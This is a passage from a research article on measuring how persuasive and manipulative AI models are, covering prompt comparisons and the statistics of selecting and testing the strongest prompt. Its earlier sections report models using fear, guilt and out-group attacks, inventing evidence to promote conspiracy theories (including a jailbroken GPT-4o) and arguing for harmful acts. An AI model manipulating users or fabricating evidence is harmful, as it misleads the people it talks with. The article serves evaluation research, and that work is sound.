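| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: switched sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. On policy, the odds of switching sides were 0.84 with the goal-only prompt (46 people switched for every 54 who didn't) and 0.46 with the cards, an odds ratio of 1.83. The share of people who switched was about 45 percent higher with the goal-only prompt (46 percent versus 31 percent), not 83 percent higher.

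Each domain also had one further outcome, such as signing a petition, making 12 comparisons between the two prompts. After correction for multiple tests, the manipulation prompt did significantly better in three: strengthening views on investments, and both measures of belief on health. It was at least slightly ahead in the other nine. For switching sides on policy, it led by about 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −3 to 10, so a lead large enough to matter is still possible.

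Pooling prompts can hide differences between them, as the health results show. Compared with the cards, the manipulation prompt increased switching by 9 points, while the goal-only prompt reduced it by 6, although that reduction was not significant. Combining the two prompts gives an increase of less than 2 points, which would suggest that Gemini hardly influenced people. The health cards, which showed supposed user reviews, were also unusually persuasive, which may partly explain Gemini's weak results on health.

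### More manipulation, but not reliably more influence

Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies under the manipulation prompt and in 8.8 percent under the goal-only prompt. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group. The manipulation prompt more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but produced no detectable difference in any of the four policy outcomes.

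Within conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on out-groups and attempts to cast doubt on sources such as the media were associated with more. None of the cues was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations from transcripts, so a model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The automated checker agreed with human labels 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 percent on a set chosen to include borderline ones.

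Only the goal-only prompt is described as banning deception, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fear or guilt. But it does show that counting manipulative cues is a poor substitute for measuring opinions, and that a model with an innocent-looking prompt and a hidden goal can be nearly as influential as one told to manipulate.

### Ordinary use

Most people who talk to a chatbot have not asked it to persuade them, and nobody has given it a side to argue. Poungpeth and colleagues ran 6,000 simulated conversations, some with an instruction to persuade and the others without. The instruction made models more forceful. The share of replies that used framing (presenting information in a way that favours one conclusion) rose by 18 percentage points from about a third. The share that encouraged the user to reflect fell by nearly 18 points, to 3.7 percent.

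Replies also varied by subject. Without the instruction, models offered encouragement in 53 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 20 percent overall. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that studies designed to maximise persuasion are very different from everyday conversations.

That seems right about style, but counts of techniques are a weak guide to influence. Almost any reply that gives reasons could count as an appeal to logic, for example. Measuring influence would require real users and a control group. It would also require deciding which direction counts as persuasion, because a model with no assigned position may move some people one way and some the other. Those movements could cancel out in an average even if many people changed their minds.

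### Permission to lie

Prompts can also differ in what they allow. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. One used a "jailbroken" version with its safeguards removed, and two used the standard version. The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction, on a scale from 0 to 100. The studies had no control group, so these are before-and-after changes. However, earlier research with the same method found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated.

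| Model and instruction | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken, may invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, must be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

When allowed to lie, the model promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. Requiring it to be accurate cut the effect of promoting them by about 60 percent and left the effect of debunking them almost unchanged.

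In these studies, debunking had a clear advantage over promoting only when the model was required to be accurate. Averaging the two standard versions would give about 8 points for promoting and 12 for debunking, which a reader might mistake for a general advantage of 4 points. The average also has no obvious use. Someone spreading a conspiracy theory would not tell the model to be accurate, so the relevant figure for misuse is 11.9 points. A developer deciding whether to add an accuracy rule needs the difference between the two results.

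The accuracy comparison is less reliable than a comparison within a single experiment because each version had its own sample. People in the accuracy study were on average 11 years younger than those in the study before it. But debunking worked about equally well in both studies, which makes it less likely that the younger group was just harder to persuade.

The model could also mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out context. When the standard model had permission to lie, belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims.

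### How refusals enter the estimate

A model that has been told to promote a conspiracy theory may refuse, or may argue against it. If a is the share of conversations in which it tries, the effect across everyone assigned to that prompt is

a × (effect when it tries) + (1 − a) × (effect when it doesn't).

Under the accuracy requirement, GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 85.2 percent of conversations. In the others, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. Belief rose by 4.55 points overall, so it rose by about (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852, or 7.8 points, when the model argued for the theory. The accuracy requirement reduced the overall rise by roughly 7 points, about 4 because the arguments were weaker and 3 because the model didn't argue for the theory in some conversations.

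In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues gave four other models permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories, and people believed it, so its result does not mean that it is bad at persuasion. Refusals may also explain part of Gemini's deficit relative to Claude. If both models' failed attempts lowered belief by 14.4 points, as GPT-4o's did, the gap between them falls from 7 points to about 4 when both try.

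Leaving out refusals can bias the comparison, because the remaining conversations are no longer a random sample. A model may agree to argue only for the more plausible theories, which are probably easier to promote. To reduce this bias in the first three studies, Costello and colleagues checked whether the model would also have complied with the opposite instruction in each conversation, and compared only the conversations where it would have complied with either one. Under the accuracy requirement, promoting was still 3.1 points less effective than debunking (interval 0.1 to 6.1).

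The figure for everyone assigned to the prompt is the right one for a person who uses it once and accepts the result. Someone determined to misuse the model would try again. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 21.4 percent chance of complying on each attempt, the chance that it would comply at least once in five attempts would be 70 percent (1 − 0.786⁵). The real chance is probably lower, since a model that refuses a topic once is likely to refuse it again. The person could also rewrite the prompt or switch to another model.

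Refusal rates depend on the prompt and settings. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would argue for clearly harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 percent on its high one. Removing two sentences from the prompt lowered its rate to 75 percent. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. A safety assessment should therefore report the attempt rate and the effect when the model tries, as well as the combined figure.

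### What rules and guidance ask for

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines elicitation as enhancing a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities, tendencies and effects "that can likely be attained".

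This definition supports looking for strong prompts, but it doesn't make the maximum the only result that matters. It covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so a goal-only prompt is relevant too. The word "likely" suggests a misuser with realistic rather than unlimited resources. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists ways to show that an evaluation is sound, including large enough samples, adequate statistical power and repeated tests with prompts of different strengths. It also suggests documenting how the test differs from real-world conditions.

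The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically inflict such harm on participants, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, so they measure smaller changes in belief and behaviour. Even with a perfect best-prompt estimate, researchers wouldn't know how much serious harm these changes lead to.

Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. This level concerns what a model can do when someone tries to misuse it, and the company says it simulated misuse by prompting its models to manipulate people.

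Such a threshold is useful only if the tests can detect a model crossing it. Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro found no evidence that the model manipulated people more effectively than earlier ones. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of people switching sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the intervals were too wide to establish a difference. They think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more persuasive. The wide intervals make that conclusion uncertain, but they also mean the tests did not rule out an increase.

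METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes guidance on approximating a model's full potential. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, evaluators start with basic elicitation, examine how the model fails and then target those failures. METR has also studied how large a "safety margin" evaluators should add for improvements that people make after testing. Its guidance concerns models that carry out tasks on their own, but a margin would suit persuasion too, because a model may be more persuasive than its best tested prompt shows. If reply selection typically adds 2 points, for example, an assessment that tested only prompts could add at least that much to its highest reliable result.

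Evidence about ordinary use has to come from other sources. In July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office and companies that had signed the code discussed how data on real-world use could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For persuasion, the most useful data would show how often people give models a position to argue for and what instructions they write when they do.

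## Why the best of several results is overstated

Reporting a model's strongest prompt also tends to overstate that prompt's effect. In the UK experiments, the debate prompt did best in the first set of conversations, with a gain of 1.97 points over the plain prompt, but it gained no more than 1.16 points in any other set. A study that had stopped after the first set and reported only its strongest prompt would have picked the wrong one and exaggerated its effect. Differences between the sets may explain part of the drop, but some drop was likely anyway, because a prompt usually comes first partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

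### Choosing among equally good prompts

Suppose two prompts have the same true effect, and each estimate has a standard error of s. The errors are independent and normally distributed. The higher of two numbers always equals their average plus half the gap between them. The two errors average zero, so the higher estimate exceeds the truth by half the expected gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and the size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, averages 0.798 standard deviations. The expected overstatement is therefore

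½ × 0.798 × √2 × s = 0.56s.

For more prompts, the overstatement has to be calculated by computer, and it is 1.03s for four prompts and 1.42s for eight. These multipliers are the values of c in the earlier table on how many prompts a misuser tries. With 250 people per prompt and a spread of 16 points, s is about 1 point, so the best of eight identical prompts would look about 1.4 points better than it is.

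The ordinary 95 percent interval also becomes unreliable. With eight equally good prompts, the interval around the highest estimate contains the true value only if no estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 0.975⁸, or 82 percent. With 20 prompts, the probability is 60 percent. With two prompts, the interval still contains the true value 95 percent of the time, but nearly all the misses are overestimates.

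### Choosing among prompts that differ

If the prompts' true effects vary with a standard deviation of t, the estimates vary more, with a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), because they also include the errors. With eight prompts, and t and s both 1 point, the highest estimate is on average 1.42 × √2, or 2.01 points, above the average prompt.

If the true effects are also normally distributed, then on average a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of an estimate's distance from the average is real. Here that fraction is half, so the chosen prompt is truly about 1.01 points better than average. The truly best of the eight is 1.42 points better than average, but it doesn't always get the highest estimate. The table shows how these figures, in points above the average prompt, change with the standard error when t stays at 1.

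| Standard error, s | Highest estimate | True effect of the chosen prompt | True effect of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 1.42 |

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) names the gaps between these columns. When s is 1, the highest estimate exceeds the chosen prompt's true effect by 1.01 points (the "selective" winner's curse) and the best prompt's true effect by 0.59 points (the "global" winner's curse). The difference, 0.42 points, is the regret, which is the effect lost by choosing a prompt that isn't the best.

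A fresh test of the chosen prompt removes the overstatement but not the regret. On average, the measured effect would be 1.01 points above that of the average prompt, which is correct for the chosen prompt but 0.42 points below τmax, the effect of the best prompt available. A safety team that wants to know τmax would overestimate it from the first experiment and underestimate it from the fresh test.

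Noise can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose researchers test the same eight prompts on two identical models, with a t of 1.2 and a spread of 16 points, but recruit 1,000 people per prompt for one model and only 100 for the other. On average, the best result will be 1.9 points above the average prompt for the first model and 2.8 points above it for the second. The second model looks almost a point more persuasive, even though the true effect of its chosen prompt is smaller on average (1.0 points above the average prompt, compared with 1.6).

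### What the calculation assumes

In these formulas, s is the standard error of each prompt group's own average, which is smaller than the standard error of the persuasive effect. The error from the shared control group cancels out when prompts are compared, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first. Including it in s would make the bias look too large, but it still belongs in the confidence interval for the chosen prompt's effect.

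The groups must also be about equal in size. If one prompt has far fewer people than the rest, its estimate is noisier, so it is more likely to rank first by chance.

The bias is small when the best prompt is far ahead or the sample is very large. In the UK experiments, each prompt had about 10,000 conversations, so s was about 0.16 points. With a t of 1.2, choosing the best of the eight prompts would overstate its effect by about 0.03 points, so the winner's curse does not explain the information prompt's overall lead. The bias is much larger in a study that picks the best of eight prompts separately for each model, with a few hundred people per prompt.

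### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is one remedy that needs no new data, and the multilevel models described earlier apply it automatically. It reduces the highest estimate's lead over the average to a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of its original size. In the main example, the lead falls from 2.01 points to 1.01, which is exactly the true lead on average.

The correction depends on t, which is hard to estimate from a few prompts. In the earlier example with four prompts, the estimate of t was so uncertain that the correction could leave the strongest prompt with anything from none to 96 percent of its lead.

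Shrinkage also works badly if one prompt is exceptional. Suppose seven prompts have no effect, the eighth has an effect of 3 points, and s is 1. Even if all eight estimates happen to be exactly right and the researchers know the spread of the true effects, shrinkage reduces the 3 to about 1.8. The formula treats the true effects as draws from one normal distribution, in which such an outlier would be rare. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) point out in *Inference on Winners* that this kind of shrinkage removes the winner's curse only when the assumed distribution matches the true effects. In their simulations of choosing neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility, shrinkage reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

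### Intervals that allow for selection

Andrews and colleagues instead adjust the confidence interval, without assuming any distribution for the true effects. Their conditional method uses the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's. Given the runner-up's estimate, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The confidence interval consists of the values of the true effect that would make the observed estimate unsurprising under this truncated distribution.

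If the winner leads by three standard errors, the cut-off hardly affects the corrected estimate. If it leads by one, the correction lowers the estimate by about 0.3 standard errors, but if it leads by only a tenth of a standard error, the correction lowers it by almost 7. An estimate just above the cut-off is evidence that the true effect is low, but it provides little information about how low, so the interval can become very wide.

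A second method, projection, widens the intervals for all the prompts until they are likely to contain all the true effects at once, so the winner's interval is likely to contain its true effect whichever prompt wins. For eight prompts, the intervals widen about as much as in the earlier correction for eight comparisons. Projection never produces absurdly long intervals, but it keeps them just as wide when the winner is obvious, and it doesn't correct the winner's estimate.

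The hybrid method applies the conditional method within a very wide projection interval, which limits how long the resulting interval can be. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticizes hybrid intervals for never quite returning to ordinary ones when the winner stands out. With the default setting that Andrews and colleagues recommend, though, the hybrid interval is only slightly wider in that case, extending at most 2.00 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

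Andrews and colleagues applied all three methods to a fundraising experiment by Karlan and List, who sent 50,083 previous donors either a standard letter or one of 36 versions offering to match donations. The best version raised $1.52 per letter, a cent more than the next best.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Projection | – | $0.40 to $2.63 |
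| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

A letter can't raise less than nothing, so Andrews and colleagues cut the conditional interval off at zero. The hybrid interval is more useful, but its point estimate of $0.20 is poor. The 36 versions raised $0.92 on average, and there is no reason to think the apparent winner was much worse than the rest. The method uses the other results only to work out how the winner was selected, so it doesn't take this into account. Shrinkage would have put the estimate between $0.92 and $1.52.

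These intervals also differ in what they guarantee. Suppose the information prompt wins, and a campaign wants to know how persuasive that particular prompt is. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that this kind of question needs an interval that would be right 95 percent of the time among all the experiments in which the information prompt won. Only the conditional method guarantees this. Projection and hybrid intervals are right 95 percent of the time across all the prompts that might have won. That is enough for judging a procedure that picks prompts, but the intervals can be right much less often when a weak prompt wins by a fluke.

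Bakshi and colleagues keep the stronger guarantee and avoid the longest intervals by adding a little randomness to the selection, which sometimes picks a close scorer instead of the top one. In their example, the older conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. The drawback is that researchers may have to report the second-best result, which could be awkward to explain.

None of these corrections is best for every purpose. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of small experiments with two treatments, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the treatments differed greatly. Cross-fitting, which the next section explains, did best when they were equally good. The uncorrected results worked well throughout for deciding which prompt to use. Bias correction can make that decision harder because it usually adds noise.

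### Evidence from campaign advertisements

The winner's curse depends on how much real persuasive messages differ. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers 146 experiments in which Democratic or left-leaning American campaigns tested 617 of their own video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The testing company supplied every experiment that met the study's criteria, so campaigns could not withhold their failures.

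Hewitt and colleagues estimated the spread of the true effects by subtracting the variation that chance would produce. The table gives effects on voting intentions, in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects, t | Average people per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 479 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.47 | 348 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 717 |

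The published intervals suggest that individual answers in the presidential tests had a spread of roughly 20 points after adjustment. With 717 people per ad, s was then about 0.75 points, more than twice the spread of the true effects. If a campaign tested five such ads, the winner would score about 1.8 points on average, but its true effect would average about 1.0. The ad with the largest true effect would average about 1.2. Choosing the winner would therefore beat choosing at random by about 0.2 points, rather than the full point that the results appear to show.

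Many of the tests were much smaller. The archive's *Dataverse Appendix* (2024) lists between 34 and 3,557 people per ad, so if answers varied equally across tests, the standard error in the smallest test was about ten times that in the largest. The ads with the highest estimated effects would therefore come mostly from small tests.

Even so, small real gains are valuable to a campaign that reaches millions of people. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a campaign with $5 million to spend, which could win about 25,000 votes without testing. Spending the best share of the money on tests gained another 15,197 votes. The simulation counted each chosen ad's true effect, so the winner's curse does not inflate this figure. But it assumes that differences between ads in a survey shrink in proportion when the ads run in a real campaign, which nobody has properly tested.

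### Megastudies

Megastudies, which test many treatments on one population at the same time, have a similar problem with their headline results. *Making megastudies more effective* (Bowen, Green and Simmons, 2022) reanalysed three of them. One tested 19 text messages encouraging patients at two American health systems to get a flu vaccine, with about 2,365 people per message. The messages raised vaccination by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the best one appeared to raise it by 4.6.

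Bowen and colleagues then simulated the experiment with 19 messages that all had the same true effect of 2.1 points. On average, the best message appeared to have an effect of 4.0 points. The formula above gives the same answer. With s at about 1.02 points and c at 1.84 for 19 messages, 2.1 + 1.84 × 1.02 = 4.0. Chance alone would therefore produce most of the lead that the best message had in the real experiment.

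The shrinkage methods Bowen and colleagues tried removed 71 to 88 percent of the differences between messages. The method that best predicted data left out of the calculation removed 85 percent, which would reduce the winning message's effect from 4.6 points to about 2.5. They also cite a later experiment in which the winning message's wording did no better than simply telling patients that a vaccine was available.

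The choice of statistical method mattered more in the second megastudy, which tested 53 programmes for encouraging gym members to exercise. Two shrinkage methods removed 77 percent of the differences between programmes and predicted better than two others, which removed only 20 and 8 percent. For the best programme, the lower end of the ordinary interval was 0.20 extra gym visits a week. It was 0.07 with projection and slightly below zero with the hybrid method.

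The third experiment tested 22 messages about flu vaccines on 680,000 Walmart customers, and shrinkage removed only 7 to 24 percent of the differences between messages. This was mainly because messages repeated over several days worked better than those sent on a single day. Among the 11 repeated messages, shrinkage removed 72 to 100 percent of the differences, even with more than 300,000 people, so the experiment could not show which wording was best.

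In a persuasion study that tests several wordings of each strategy, the strategies could differ a lot in persuasiveness while wordings of the same strategy hardly differ. Shrinking every prompt's estimate towards one overall average would then correct the best wording's estimate too little. Researchers should instead shrink each wording's estimate towards the average for its strategy, and the strategy averages towards each other.

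### Where selection hides

All these corrections require researchers to know how many results the best one was chosen from. Published reports often understate this number.

If researchers pilot 20 prompts on a few people each and publish only the best result, readers see one prompt with an ordinary interval and can't tell that it beat 19 others. Using the pilot to choose four prompts and then testing those on new people is much less harmful, because the pilot doesn't bias the new estimates. Picking the best of the four still overstates its effect, but by less. The average of the four will also probably be higher than the average for prompts in general.

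Researchers can also select among pairs of models and prompts. Five models with eight prompts each make 40 pairs. If all 40 are equally persuasive, the highest estimate is too high by 2.16s, compared with 1.42s for the best of eight, so a correction for the eight prompts alone would be too small. Chen and colleagues' results for each model's better prompt are slightly biased in the same way. The bias is largest for models whose two prompts had similar effects and close to zero for GPT-5, whose prompts differed by more than 9 points. The apparent tie between GPT-5 and Claude therefore probably overstates Claude's persuasiveness slightly.

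A study that uses only one prompt can still overstate its effect if it measures attitudes, voting intentions and petition signatures, then leads with whichever moved most. When a study uses one outcome to choose a prompt, reporting a different outcome reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it. If the errors in the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, half the overstatement, measured in standard errors, carries over to the second outcome.

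Researchers can just as easily pick out the best subgroup or location. MIT's *How to avoid a “winner’s curse” for social programs* (2024) describes JOBSTART, a job-training programme that researchers tested in 13 American cities in the 1980s. It had little benefit in 12 of them, but participants in San Jose later earned about $6,500 a year more than their peers. The Department of Labor tried the San Jose approach in 12 more cities, and the gains did not reappear.

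Selection can also affect explanations of why a message works. Hewitt and colleagues checked more than 20 features of the campaign ads, such as their tone, their use of facts and the emotions they aimed to provoke. In 2018, ads that aimed to provoke anger did 3.0 points better on voting intentions (standard error 1.0). For the two sets of 2020 ads, the estimates were 0.4 and 0.2 points. Different ads may work in different elections, as Hewitt and colleagues argue, but a large association picked from a long list would probably have shrunk anyway.

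Selection is hardest to notice when researchers rewrite a prompt as they go. They test a version, change a sentence, test it again and keep whichever did better. If ten versions are all equally persuasive and each gets one test, the one they keep will look better than it is by 1.54 standard errors on average. The prompt will seem to improve steadily, because the best score so far can never fall. Some of the changes may have helped, but researchers can't tell how much from the scores they used to choose them.

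## Procedures for choosing a strategy and testing it fairly

Researchers can avoid this bias by measuring the chosen prompt's effect on people whose responses were not used to choose it. This leaves fewer participants for finding a good prompt, and the main procedures differ in how they divide participants between searching and measuring.

### Splitting the sample

A split-sample study has four steps:

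1. Randomly divide the participants into a selection group and a test group.
2. Try every candidate prompt on the selection group and pick the one with the highest average.
3. Freeze the exact wording of that prompt, along with the model version and settings.
4. Run the frozen prompt and a control condition on the test group, and report that result as the prompt's effect.

In the earlier example, the true effects of eight prompts had a standard deviation of 1 point, and the full sample measured each prompt with a standard error of 1 point, leaving out the control group's error for now. Choosing with the full sample gives a prompt whose true effect is expected to be 1.01 points better than average. Choosing with half the people raises the standard error to 1.41 points and lowers the expected advantage to 1.42/√(1 + 2), or 0.82 points. Everyone in the other half can then talk to a model using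 the chosen prompt. That is four times as many people as the prompt had in the full experiment, so its standard error falls from 1 point to 0.5. The new estimate also has no selection bias, because it uses only people who weren't used to choose the prompt.

| Share of people used to choose | True advantage of the chosen prompt | Standard error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
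| 75% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 1.12 |

A campaign that mainly wants a good prompt should use more of its sample to choose among strategies, while a safety team that has to defend its estimate of persuasiveness should use more of its sample to test the chosen strategy.

Only the test group needs a control condition. In the selection group, researchers are comparing prompts with each other, so the control average cancels out. If half the test group serves as the control, the standard error of the persuasive effect is 1 point, not 0.5.

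Adding the selection data back in at the end would make the combined estimate 0.18 points too high, because one in nine of the chosen prompt's participants would come from the selection group, whose average is about 1.64 points too high. The standard error would fall only from 0.50 to 0.47.

The UK experiments show why a fresh test matters. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of learning from the conversations in their first experiment, then tested both in the second. They trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which made the models only 0.26 points more persuasive (p = .230). They also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to pick among Llama's draft replies, which added 2.32 points. Part of this difference may come from how the 9,000 conversations were selected. One person's change of opinion is mostly noise, so the most persuasive conversations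 will include many with people who would have moved anyway.

### Cross-fitting

A split sample works best when researchers can still decide how to assign participants to prompts. If the experiment is already over, they can use cross-fitting, which draws on every participant's data both to choose a prompt and to test it. They divide the participants into, say, five equal parts, or folds. They set one fold aside, pick the best prompt using the other four, and record how that prompt did in the fold they set aside. They repeat this for each fold and average the five results.

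In the running example, each choice uses 80 percent of the people, so the expected advantage is 0.95 points. But only the people in each fold who got the chosen prompt count toward the estimate, so the standard error is about 1 point, twice that of the half-and-half split.

Researchers may also choose different prompts in different folds. If they choose the information prompt in three folds and the mega prompt in two, the average across folds measures the effect of choosing a prompt this way, not the effect of either prompt. A campaign would still have to decide which one to use.

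Hackenburg and colleagues used cross-fitting to estimate how persuasive a model could be under the most favourable conditions. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the average attitude change in each condition from the experiment, the model, any extra training for persuasion, the prompt and whether the model received personal information. Each conversation's prediction came from a forest fitted without the fold of data containing that conversation. The researchers then measured the actual attitude change in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

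The persuasive effect in those 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points across all the conversations in the analysis. With a standard deviation of 16 points, 500 conversations give a standard error of about 0.7 points. The models also made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, across all the conversations.

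The paper doesn't specify the number of folds for this method or whether the researchers split the data by conversation, person or condition. Many people took part more than once, so splitting conversations at random would often put the same person in both the training and test data. Any such overlap probably did little harm, because the forest had no information about individuals and easily persuaded people were no more likely than others to get a strong condition.

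Dividing by condition would have been a harder test, because the forest would have had to recognise a strong combination it had never seen. The result may also be biased slightly downwards. If a condition does badly in one fold by chance, it looks better in the others, so the forest's prediction for that fold is too high. Picking the top 500 from all the folds together then slightly favours folds where a condition did badly by chance.

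The 6.5-point gap can't be attributed to prompting alone, because the forest could also choose the model, the extra training and the personalisation. Under the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o came within about half a point of the 15.9, so much of the gap probably comes from giving the strongest models that prompt. Prompting's share of the gap also depends on the model, since the prompt helped some models more than others. To isolate the effect of prompting, researchers would have to cross-fit within one model and vary only the prompt.

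### Adaptive assignment

Researchers can also assign fewer people to weak prompts as results come in. *Adaptive Experimental Design* (Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, 2021) explains a common method called Thompson sampling. Researchers divide the first batch of people equally among the prompts. They then calculate the probability that each prompt is the best, assign the next batch in proportion to those probabilities, and repeat.

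Suppose two petition prompts have each been tried on one person, and only the person given prompt 1 signed. If every signing rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that prompt 1 is better is now 5/6, so the next person gets prompt 1 with that probability.

Offer-Westort and colleagues simulated experiments with nine treatments and ten batches of 100 people, running 10,000 simulations for each scenario. The typical errors are in percentage points.

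| Success rates | Found the best, adaptive | Found the best, equal groups | Typical error for the best, adaptive | Typical error for the best, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 20%, eight at 10% | 96.8% | 90.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 71.5% | 63.5% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 19.3% | 18.0% | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Adaptive assignment helps when one treatment is clearly ahead. When the treatments are nearly equal, it is barely more likely than non-adaptive assignment to find the best one, and it measures that treatment's effect less precisely. Persuasion prompts will often be closer to this second case. In the running example, the best of the eight prompts leads the runner-up by only 0.57 standard errors on average.

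#### Why ordinary averages go wrong

Adaptive assignment also biases ordinary averages. A prompt with an unlucky start gets few more people, so its average tends to stay too low, while a prompt with a lucky start gets many more, which brings its average back towards the true value. In an example from the article's appendix, two treatments both succeed half the time. Each gets one person, and Thompson sampling then assigns a third. The expected average for each treatment is 0.458, not 0.5.

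*Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design* corrects the appendix, which presents 0.708, the expected average of whichever treatment looks better, as a result of adaptive assignment. In the same example with fixed 50–50 assignment, that average is 0.750, so the winner's curse arises in both designs and is slightly worse with fixed assignment.

The usual remedy is inverse probability weighting, which weights each person by one over their probability of getting the prompt they got. Someone who had a 10 percent chance of getting their prompt counts ten times, and someone who had a 50 percent chance counts twice. In *Supporting Information for Adaptive Experimental Design*, Offer-Westort and colleagues show that one such estimator is unbiased even in small samples. Weighting doesn't remove the winner's curse, though, because researchers still pick the highest estimate.

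Weighting also deals with changes over time, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* warns can exaggerate the leader's advantage. Suppose two prompts are equally good, and a news story raises everyone's final ratings from 50 in the first week to 54 in the second. Each week has 1,000 participants. Prompt A gets half of them in the first week and, after a lucky start, 90 percent in the second. Its unweighted average is 52.6 and prompt B's is 50.7, a 1.9-point gap that the prompts didn't cause. Weighting counts both weeks equally and brings each prompt's expected average to 52. But prompt B's second-week result then depends on only 100 people, each with a large weight. EGAP suggests always assigning some people by fixed probabilities, which keeps such groups from getting too small.

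Even with weighting, 95 percent intervals for the best treatment contained the true value only 88 percent of the time in the simulations where the treatments were nearly equal.

Thompson sampling poses a further problem for persuasion studies because it treats the control group as another weak option and soon stops assigning people to it. Offer-Westort and colleagues propose a version that keeps the control group about as large as the leading treatment group. When one treatment was clearly best, this version's typical error for the effect relative to the control was 2.9 points, compared with 3.8 for equal-sized groups. When the treatments were nearly equally effective, its error was 4.1 points, compared with 3.3 for equal-sized groups.

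#### Wordings that compete with each other

Offer-Westort and colleagues also used Thompson sampling to compare eight versions of a ballot measure on right-to-work laws, which limit compulsory union membership and fees. There were four proposals, each tested with and without being described as a constitutional amendment. One version took an early lead and ended with 721 respondents and 92.6 percent support. The other version of the same proposal got only 82 respondents, but its weighted estimate was slightly higher, at 93.4 percent.

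The same thing could easily happen with two wordings of an evidence prompt. It would be better to adapt the share of people assigned to each strategy and choose the wording at random within each strategy.

Besides finding the best option, adaptive designs can estimate how much an effect varies. In *Adaptive Randomization in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Gosciak, Molitor and Lundberg (2026) developed a design that estimates the range of effects a single attribute can have, depending on the other attributes. A persuasion study could use a similar design to find the models that a prompt helps most and least.

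Most of these complications disappear if researchers use adaptive assignment only to choose a prompt, then test that prompt on new people with fixed group sizes. Ordinary averages and confidence intervals are valid for that test. The choosing stage doesn't need many batches, since Offer-Westort and colleagues found that most of the gain in precision comes from going from one batch to two.

### Screening with simulated listeners

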